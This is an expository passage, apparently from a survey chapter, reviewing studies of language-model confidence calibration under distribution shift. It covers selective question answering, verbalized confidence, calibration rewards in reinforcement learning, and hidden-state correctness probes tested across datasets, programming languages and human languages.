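The speech and street-scene tests used one new dataset at a time, so a developer could in principle have set a separate threshold for each. A question-answering service rarely can, because familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive mixed together, with nothing to show which are which. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this situation in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. To answer the questions, they trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, where each question comes with a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a stretch of text from it.

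Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets in the same format: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (trivia and quiz-show questions with snippets from the web), Natural Questions (queries typed into a search engine) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The task model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 18% of SearchQA questions, and between 40% and 48% of the questions in each of the other four datasets.

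### One threshold for two kinds of question

When the model's top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets, so the transfer condition from the theory section fails badly. The score is too low for SQuAD and too high for the others. It is too low for SQuAD because the test set accepts several answers to a question, while the training set gives only one. When Kamath and colleagues removed the additional answers, the scores were well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high elsewhere.

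Miscalibration of this kind need not hurt selective prediction on either dataset alone, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. But when questions from both datasets are pooled, a calibration error that differs between them also makes the order wrong. For example, an unfamiliar question scored 0.75 might have a 60% chance of a correct answer, while a SQuAD question scored 0.6 has an 80% chance. Any threshold low enough to accept the SQuAD question would also accept the riskier unfamiliar one.

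To improve on the raw probability, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator to predict whether the task model's answer is correct. The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and a third dataset, different from the one in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 ways of choosing the third dataset and the test dataset.

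| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, task model also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from the task model's accuracy of about 60% on the mixture. With a perfect ranking, the model would first answer every question it gets right, then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total. It would reach that point at 60/0.8, or 75% coverage.

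Answering every SQuAD question and refusing all the others would give 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. The raw probability is poor enough to do slightly worse than this crude rule, with 48.2% coverage in the first row. However, the rule would need a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions, and the real detector that Kamath and colleagues tried did not do well. The rule would also refuse every unfamiliar question, though the task model usually gets 40% or more of them right.

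The calibrator's advantage over the top probability depended on the proportions of the mixture, and it nearly disappeared when all the questions came from SQuAD or all came from the other dataset. This supports the explanation that pooling the datasets causes the damage. The top probability may still rank unfamiliar questions poorly, since the result shows only that this calibrator ranks them little better.

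### Which other data help

The calibrator outperformed the top probability for every pair of datasets, but the margin varied widely. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because none of the others focuses on combining facts. As with the image corruptions in earlier sections, additional data were most useful when they resembled the target data.

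Passage length mattered a great deal to the calibrator, whose coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without it. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, which makes questions harder. Typical lengths also vary greatly between datasets, so the calibrator can use length as a rough clue to where a question came from. This could mislead it on a dataset whose passages are as long as SQuAD's.

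Averaging the task model's probabilities over 30 dropout passes gave 57.5% coverage, slightly more than the calibrator did. This required no data from a third dataset, but it took 30 times the computation. Giving the calibrator the dropout results raised coverage to 60.0%.

Some of the remaining errors were acceptable answers that had been marked wrong. In one experiment, with NewsQA as the third dataset and TriviaQA as the target, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the cases where the calibrator had been most confident in an answer marked wrong. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter stretch of the right text. These incorrect labels made the calibrator look more overconfident than it was.

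Labelled questions from the target dataset itself are better used to retrain the task model than to train a calibrator. Training the task model on 2,000 of them and using its top probability as the confidence score gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.35%, compared with 17.87% for training a calibrator on them (lower is better). Retraining corrects some wrong answers, whereas a calibrator can only withhold them. Retraining raised accuracy from 18% to 60% on SearchQA and from 43% to 55% on Natural Questions. Training the task model on a third dataset usually raised accuracy on the target much less, so that data was better used to train a calibrator, which gave an area of 18.47% against 19.61%.

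### Too confident, or not confident enough

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shows that models do not always become overconfident when their inputs shift, although Kamath and colleagues' result fits that common claim. The researchers fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter language model to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They trained one version only on TriviaQA and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

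| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

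AUROC measures how well the estimates separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. After training on trivia alone, the estimator ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times what training on arithmetic achieved. Most of that gap must be calibration error, since both kinds of training ranked the arithmetic questions nearly equally well. On LAMBADA, both ranking and calibration failed because the estimator gave low scores to almost everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by scoring everything 0.5.

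The trivia-trained estimator was mostly underconfident on the new tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but changed the error there from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues report this reversal only for GSM8K, so it is not evidence that varied training data generally cause overconfidence. But it shows that the same model can be underconfident or overconfident on the same questions, depending on the data used to train its estimator.

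Underconfidence also appeared in an early attempt to have a model write out its confidence. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer with a percentage. The training questions involved addition and subtraction, and the target percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. Median accuracy across the types was 21%. One test set had questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and median accuracy there was 65%. On these easier questions, the percentages were too low by an average of about 16 points. Giving every answer the same confidence did worse, missing by 31 points.

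Much of this happens because confidence usually moves in the same direction as accuracy when questions get harder or easier, but not as far. If accuracy falls by 20 points and average confidence by 8, overconfidence grows by 12 points. If both rise by those amounts, overconfidence shrinks by 12 points and may turn into underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) documents this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, in more recent models. Their stated confidence averaged 88% against an accuracy of 79%, and overconfidence rose with difficulty, though according to the paper, difficulty does not explain all of the overconfidence.

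Shifted test sets are usually harder for the task model than its training data, which is probably why overconfidence is the more familiar result. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the trivia-trained estimator's scores on LAMBADA, which were low whether or not the model could do the task. An unfamiliar format can also lower an estimator's scores, even when the model can do the task.

### Phrases that change their meaning

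Since 2022, much of the research has moved to confidence that a model writes in its reply, as a number or a phrase. This confidence is available even when a company withholds the model's probabilities. Its calibration also matters because users read it directly.

If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 65% of the time on every kind of question, a developer could measure that rate once and treat the phrase as 65% confidence, even if people use it differently. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a rate holds from one kind of question to another. They used seven models, including GPT-4o and smaller open models, and seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. For each phrase, model and dataset, they measured how often answers containing the phrase were right on the training questions,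 then used that rate as the confidence score for test answers containing it.

Translating the models' confidence phrases into numbers gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.2% when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average rose to 17.7% when the translation was based on a different dataset. Asking the models for a numerical confidence gave an ECE of 16.6% and required no labelled data. Six of the seven models did better with numerical confidence than with phrases translated using another dataset.

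The order of the phrases by accuracy also varied between datasets. The rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order, so even if "quite sure" answers are more accurate than "likely" ones on one dataset, they may not be on another. Rare phrases do not explain this, since the average was the same among phrases that occurred at least 100 times. A phrase's accuracy on a dataset was closely related to the model's overall accuracy there, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Fairly certain" answers therefore tend to be right more often on easy datasets than on hard ones, and the phrase distinguishes less well between questions within a dataset.

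More accurate models used phrases more consistently. Across the seven models, the correlation between overall accuracy and how much a phrase's accuracy varied between datasets was −0.88. This suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, though seven models is a small sample. Even so, GPT-4o's ECE with translated phrases rose from 8.6% within a dataset to 11.8% across datasets, and its rank correlation was only 0.28.

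### The same question in other words

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested a within-dataset shift much smaller than a move from trivia to law. They kept each question fixed and reworded only the instructions, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer for the question", or from asking for a probability between 0 and 1 to asking for a percentage. They tested five kinds of confidence score with nine language models on questions from four datasets. They measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of an answer's confidence across the wordings. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence scores got 0.728.

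| Confidence score | Robustness | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.382 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.916 | 0.729 | 0.287 |
| Model's probability that its answer is "true" | 0.939 | 0.774 | 0.276 |
| Platt scaling of the answer's probability | 0.984 | 0.766 | 0.239 |
| Separate classifier | 0.987 | 0.754 | 0.211 |

Stated confidence ranked last in every column. A robustness of 0.904 corresponds to a typical spread in confidence of about ten percentage points for the same answer, but for one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

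However, the comparison is slightly uneven. For stated confidence, Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence, and their seven versions included multiple-choice lists of phrases such as "better than even". For the other scores, they reworded the instruction to answer, which affects the score less directly. When they reworded only that instruction for stated confidence, its robustness rose to 0.968, above that of both unscaled probabilities. Stated confidence is therefore sensitive mainly to the wording of the request for it, and a developer can reduce that problem by keeping the wording constant.

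High robustness can also be a side effect of scores that barely change. Platt scaling, for example, reduces the spread of scores by squeezing most of them into a narrow band. Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence changes when the answer changes in meaning, and Platt scaling did worse than random scores, at 0.045 against 0.091. The separate classifier, a small BERT model that reads the question and answer, scored 0.072. It was trained on questions from the same four datasets, so its good results don't show how well it works on new datasets.

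Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to vary less than its individual scores. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), switching to a percentage scale did not change the direction of the error for any model, and it changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by less than 0.10 for four of five models. All the main models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-choice test where they got only 16% to 29% right. But the amount of overconfidence depended on the task, so a correction measured on one benchmark would not suit another.

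### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution and confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty, where C is the correctness label:

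reward = C − (q − C)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals p, and the first grows with p, so the model gains nothing by giving up accuracy to make calibration easier. This can fail if the penalty is doubled, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With a calibrated q, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Accuracy on the hardest questions of one dataset fell from 21% to 10%. Their experiments also showed that the choice of reward can push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, though they trained and tested on the same datasets.

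This argument does not apply to questions outside the training distribution. To study such questions, Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant passages removed. They then tested it on six other datasets, including TriviaQA, GSM8K and graduate-level science questions.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six others | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six others |
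|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model trained for calibration kept almost all of its ranking ability on the new datasets, but its ECE rose sevenfold. The separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model of the same size, got worse at both ranking and calibration. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging its answers, but they did not test this explanation. They acknowledge that calibration error on new datasets is often still high.

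The advantage in ranking was smaller when training used mathematics problems. AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The separate classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55. Starting with a short round of supervised training on worked examples lowered ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but reduced accuracy there from 51% to 44%. A later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports better results from a supervised step aimed at calibration. With training again on mathematics, this step improved calibration and ranking for every reinforcement-learning method in the comparison, and also raised accuracy.

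Damani and colleagues also checked for overconfidence with a method that requires no labels. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence given to each distinct answer. Since only one can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which shows overconfidence.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

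In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of transfer from 2026. Their models state their confidence before reasoning about a problem and again after answering it. The reward compares the first number with the success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was correct. They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the second confidence on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table compares this method with training for correctness alone.

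| Test set | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, correctness only, 7B | ECE, CALIBER, 7B | AUROC, CALIBER, 7B | ECE, CALIBER, 30B | AUROC, CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 78% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

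On TriviaQA, both models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as on mathematics, although calibration got worse. On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error (ECE) was still below 0.1, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.585. The larger model did well on both measures on GPQA, although that set has only 198 questions.

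Calibration failed most clearly on SimpleQA, where confidence fell, as it should, but much less than accuracy. The smaller model got 5% of the questions right, and its ECE of 0.296 is consistent with an average confidence of about 35%. This is a large improvement on the model trained for correctness alone, whose ECE corresponds to an average confidence of about 84%. Still, a user who saw 35% would not expect 95% of the answers to be wrong. The larger model did even worse.

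Finlay and colleagues also reran several earlier methods under the same conditions, and for the smaller model their own method had the lowest ECE on all three new datasets. Sometimes an earlier method was best at ranking answers by confidence. On TriviaQA, a method that rewards the model for giving a single confidence that matches its success rate over several attempts had an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.809 for theirs.

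*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, even after calibration training, models stated only a few different confidence values on programming tasks and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. In 2022, GPT-3 similarly appeared to produce only percentages that had occurred in its training data. The 2026 paper instead derives confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

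In one experiment by Finlay and colleagues, good results on the source were a poor guide to transfer. They swapped the two targets, so that confidence stated before reasoning had to match the correctness of one answer and confidence stated afterwards had to match the success rate. On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was about the same with the targets swapped (0.024) as without (0.028). The swapped version had a higher ECE on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

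## Hidden-state probes tested across datasets and languages

Probes estimate confidence from a language model's internal activations, whereas most of the scores in the last section came from the model's written output or its output probabilities. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. On familiar data, they often separate right answers from wrong ones better than output probabilities do, but they can lose that advantage on new data, and researchers disagree about why.

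### How a correctness probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers. To train a probe, a researcher has the model answer a set of questions, compares each answer with a reference to get its correctness label C, and saves one activation h per answer. Logistic regression then chooses a weight for each number in h, written together as w, and a constant b. The score is

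s = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers and σ is the logistic function, as in Platt scaling. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−C log s − (1 − C) log(1 − s)

which is large when a wrong answer gets a high score or a right answer gets a low one. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies. A mass-mean probe skips the fitting and uses the average activation of right answers minus the average activation of wrong ones as its direction.

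How well a probe performs depends heavily on which token it reads, as Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Many earlier probes read the last token of the response, but in a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", correctness depends on "Hartford". For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters answering TriviaQA questions, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, and a probe on the answer itself had 0.85. The best score based on the model's output at the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, had 0.76.

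### One truth signal or many

A probe's direction might correspond to a general signal that is present whenever an answer is correct, or to features that happen to accompany correct answers in one dataset. Only a probe based on the general signal should work across datasets and languages.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, cautiously argued for a general signal. They first confirmed that a probe trained on a single dataset can fail elsewhere. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy both on TruthfulQA and on average across the other eight. Training on 41 datasets instead raised the probe's accuracy on new kinds of task to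 about 70%, which they took as a sign that one direction may work for many tasks.

The probe in that study classified right and wrong answers that the researchers supplied, some written by another language model, so it was not predicting the model's own mistakes. Its accuracy also depends on a fixed cut-off, not only on how well its scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If every score on a new dataset moved above the cut-off, the probe would classify every answer as correct and be right half the time on a balanced test, even if the ranking were perfect. The fall to 54% may therefore be partly a failure of calibration.

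Orgad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that models have several separate truth signals, each tied to a skill. They trained probes on each of ten datasets, which included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, in line with the partial transfer that earlier studies had reported. But they were generally little higher than the AUROC of the best score based on the model's output. The probes did clearly better than that score mainly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning.

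The AUROCs before subtraction overstate how well the probes transferred. Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which counts a reversed ranking as a success. They also chose the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, which a developer without labels for that dataset could not do. Both choices favour the probes, so their failure to beat the output-based score is more convincing.

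The subtraction doesn't prove that the probe and the output carry the same information. Two scores can have equal AUROCs but make different mistakes, in which case combining them would help. A test like Kalita and Singh's on images, which compared predictions with similar output margins, could check for this. The comparison is still a sensible standard, because only the probe needs labelled training data. If a probe ranks answers on new data no better than the output probabilities do, it is of little use for ranking them.

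### A new programming language and a new benchmark

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares probes with output probabilities under two kinds of shift. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem, then answered Yes or No to whether each one worked. The researchers checked these answers by running the benchmark's tests. Between 57% and 74% were right, with working and faulty programs weighted equally, so a score showing which answers to trust would be useful.

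The probe read the activation at the last token of the judging prompt. Campos and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so its raw scores reflect a base rate of 50% right verdicts. A developer would have to apply the odds correction from the theory section before treating the scores as probabilities, but the study measured only how well they ranked verdicts.

For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.761 when the training and test programs were in the same language and 0.668 when they were in different ones (Python, C++ or Java). The test problems were new in both cases. The model's own probability for its verdict, which needs no training on labels, stayed at an AUROC of about 0.64, so the probe's advantage shrank from 0.117 to 0.025. On gpt-oss, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.668 but remained well above that of the model's own probability,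 which was only slightly better than guessing (0.54).

Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries. The Qwen3-Coder probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.699 there and 0.480 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.639 there, so about 0.16 of the 0.219 fall comes from training on the wrong benchmark and 0.06 from BigCodeBench's greater difficulty. The probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.699 for the probe trained there.

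One possible reason for the failure is that Yes verdicts were less reliable on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-Coder accepted 58% of the programs on LiveCodeBench, where 55% worked, and 72% on BigCodeBench, where only 40% worked. Together with the accuracy of the verdicts, these rates imply that a Yes was right 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only 46% on BigCodeBench, while a No was right 74% of the time on both. A probe that had learned on LiveCodeBench to give high scores to clear acceptances would therefore give high scores to many wrong verdicts on BigCodeBench. Campos and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the accuracy of phrases such as "fairly certain" similarly changed from one dataset to another.

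### Recognising hard problems instead of wrong answers

An AUROC is usually pooled, which means it compares every right answer with every wrong one, including answers to different problems. The within-problem AUROC compares only answers to the same problem, and it can be much lower.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A probe that recognises only the problem scores every program for the easy one 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated. There are 100 ways to pair a working program with a faulty one. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly, because the working program comes from the easy problem and the faulty one from the hard problem. Another 18 pairs are ties, and it ranks only one pair wrongly. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its AUROC within each problem is 0.5,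 so it can't help choose a working program for either problem.

Campos and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-Coder. They trained further probes to predict whether a program works, regardless of the verdict. One used the activation at the last token of the problem description, before any code existed. The table compares it with a probe that used the judging prompt, which contains the finished program. All figures are AUROCs for probes trained and tested on the same programming language.

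| Model and what the probe could use | Pooled | Within-problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder, problem and program | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss, problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss, problem and program | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the program did not improve its pooled AUROC and barely improved its within-problem AUROC. Most of the probe's apparent ability to detect faulty programs came from recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. The gpt-oss probe could distinguish faulty from correct programs for the same problem, but its within-problem AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.609 when the programming language changed.

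Some probes depend less on question difficulty. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe pick one, accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried, including TriviaQA. All 30 answers were to the same question, so recognising hard questions could not have helped the probe choose between them. But they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset.

Predicting difficulty is useful for deciding which problems need a closer check, and difficulty may also transfer better than other signals. Probes for program correctness transferred better between the two code benchmarks than probes for verdicts, and Campos and colleagues attribute this largely to the correctness probes detecting difficult problems. Trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, the Qwen3-Coder probe scored 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. However, the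 model's own probability of answering Yes scored 0.650 without training on labels. In the other direction, the probe scored 0.697 and the model's own probability 0.815.

### Reading only what controls the verdict

If a probe fails on new data because it relies on accidental features, restricting the probe to the part of the activation that determines the model's answer might help. Huang and colleagues proposed this for ordinary question answering in 2025 and reported good transfer. Campos and colleagues adapted the method to code.

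They find the relevant part by swapping activations. The model judges one program, giving an activation h₁, and then another, giving h₂. The researchers replace a small part of h₁ with the same part of h₂ and let the model finish its judgement of the first program:

new activation = h₁ + R Rᵀ (h₂ − h₁)

Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps only the component that lies in six chosen dimensions. Training adjusts R until the swap makes the model give the second program's verdict. A logistic regression is then trained to predict Yes or No from an activation's coordinates in those six dimensions. The further the regression's output is from 0.5, the higher the confidence in the verdict.

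For Qwen3-Coder, this smaller probe had an AUROC of 0.728 after a change of programming language, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Probes on six random dimensions got only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions does not explain the improvement. The method did not help with gpt-oss, where the smaller probe reached 0.646 and the ordinary one 0.668. It also failed to transfer from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, where its AUROC was 0.485 for Qwen3-Coder. In the opposite direction it reached 0.695, well above the ordinary probe's 0.516 but only slightly above the 0.669 for the model's own probability. It was no better than the best other method at predicting whether a program works.

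A feature can control a model's verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right, since a mistaken Yes may be encoded as firmly as a correct one. In some layers of gpt-oss, the swap produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but after a change of language the six dimensions predicted correctness no better than random dimensions did. A developer therefore can't judge from successful swaps whether the probe will be useful.

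### From French to other languages

Results from human languages are more encouraging. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on five other languages without any labels from them. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers and learns the layer weights along with w and b. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of web search questions translated by humans, using the activation at the last token of the answer.

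| Test language | Model accuracy | AUROC, trained on French | AUROC, trained on the test language | ECE, trained on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The French probe ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as probes trained on those languages did, but it failed badly on Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse roughly as linguistic distance from the training language increases. The pattern is loose, since the probe did worse on English than on Russian. The pattern was also weaker on a second dataset, Global-MMLU, where the AUROC was 0.78 for French and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other languages, including Japanese.

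Errors in the labels cannot explain the Japanese result on MKQA, although the language model that marked the answers agreed less well with human annotators in Japanese than in the other languages. On the same labels, the probability Qwen3 gave its answer had an AUROC of 0.81, and a mass-mean probe had 0.83. By Orgad and colleagues' standard, the French probe's ranking added almost nothing even where the probe transferred well, because the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.81 on Spanish and 0.79 on Russian.

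The probe's advantage over raw answer probabilities was in calibration. Its ECE on Spanish, Russian and Japanese was between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the answer probabilities. But its ECE rose from 0.12 on French questions to 0.20 on Spanish ones, even though it ranked answers equally well in both languages.

Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration depends less on linguistic distance than on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages, which would make it a case of label shift. But on Global-MMLU, the French probe's ECE rose from 0.16 on French to 0.42 on Russian, and the difference in the model's accuracy, 27% in French and 22% in Russian, is too small to cause such a rise by itself. When the probe read the last token of the question instead, its ECE on Russian was 0.21, and its AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68.

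The probe seems to transfer across languages mainly because of the middle layers. Removing them from the weighted average made the French probe worse on other languages, while removing some later layers occasionally made it better. Earlier research found that the middle layers represent different languages in similar ways, so a direction learned from French activations in those layers may also work on Spanish ones.

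### Between trivia and exam questions

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained their estimator on one of two English datasets, TriviaQA or MMLU (a set of exam questions), and tested it on the other. Its average AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of an estimator trained on the test dataset.

Unlike the usual correctness probe, their estimator learns without correctness labels, so a change in the task model's error rate cannot distort its confidence estimates in the same way. For each training question, the language model writes 32 answers, and an embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network reads the activation at the last token of the question and learns to predict how those meanings will be distributed. If it predicts a wide spread, confidence is low.

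But the estimator started from a lower AUROC, averaging 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU when it was trained on the same dataset. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a loss of 0.04 to 0.05 on MMLU removes about a third or more of the estimator's advantage over guessing. Phillips and colleagues also trained an ordinary correctness probe on the same kind of activation. It did better when tested on the dataset it was trained on, with 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on MMLU.

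The estimator can also measure how well a particular answer fits the predicted distribution. This works very well for detecting answers that belong to a different question, with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models on familiar data and between 0.75 and 0.84 after a change of dataset. It barely helps with detecting wrong answers, for which the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62 even on familiar data. Most wrong answers are plausible replies to the question, so they are close in meaning to right ones.

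### Which features to read

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table shows the average AUROC of linear probes for Qwen-3-8B when the training and test datasets differed but shared a format, and when their formats also differed.

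| What the probe reads | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's activation | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Activation averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Highest output probabilities, averaged over tokens | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Probes that used full activations or attention patterns did well on new datasets in a familiar format but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the format changed, while probes that used internal variance lost almost none. Internal variance consists of only three numbers: how much the direction of the activation differs between layers, how widely the layers' activations are spread, and the entropy of the output probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. With three inputs instead of several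 thousand, a probe has fewer ways to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

Full activations did better than internal variance on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on such data would probably not choose internal variance. However, the success of internal variance may not carry over to other models. With Gemma-3-12B, several compressed features again held up better than full activations, but the ranking of the individual features changed substantially. Some single-number features were also unstable, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.

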